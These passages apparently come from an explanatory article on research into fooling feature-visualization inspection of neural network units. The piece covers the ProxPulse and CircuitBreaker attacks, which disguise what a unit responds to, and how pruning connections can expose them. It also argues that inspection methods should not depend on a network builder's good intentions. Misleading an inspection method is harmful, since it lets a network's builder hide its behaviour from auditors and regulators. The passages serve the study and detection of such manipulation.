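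A narrow dataset usually doesn't affect synthetic images, because they are generated rather than chosen from existing photographs. Methods such as VITAL have less of this advantage because they rely on photographs. When a synthetic image and the real-image regions suggest different labels, the conflict doesn't show which label is right, since the synthetic image may show only one of several things that activate the unit.

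ProxPulse can go undetected by the comparison, but it leaves other signs. Nearly identical images for dozens of units in one layer would be suspicious. Nanfack and colleagues also found traces in the connections leading to a unit. When they kept only the 30% of weights that contributed most to one unit's response, its original synthetic image reappeared.

They then designed another attack, CircuitBreaker, that also disguises these connections. It was less successful when they attacked several units' connections at once, and they say defences still need more research. Geirhos and colleagues expect a similar contest between new attacks and new ways to detect them.

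In an ordinary network, synthetic and real images can both suggest the same wrong label if the same features appear together in both. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. If the unit's synthetic image shows a realistic cow on grass, it could pass their similarity test, and the top photographs would show cows too. Testing the unit on a picture of grass without a cow would expose the mistake. Both kinds of image can also fail to reveal a second feature that the unit responds to, or weaker responses that don't fit the label.

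Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that most people who label units study networks that nobody has tried to disguise. They argue that a method for inspecting networks still shouldn't depend on the good intentions of whoever built them. This argument is strong when a company has a reason to hide something from a regulator, but it matters less to a researcher who trained the network, since ordinary training doesn't reward a network for producing misleading images. A successful attack shows that such networks can exist, but not that they are common.
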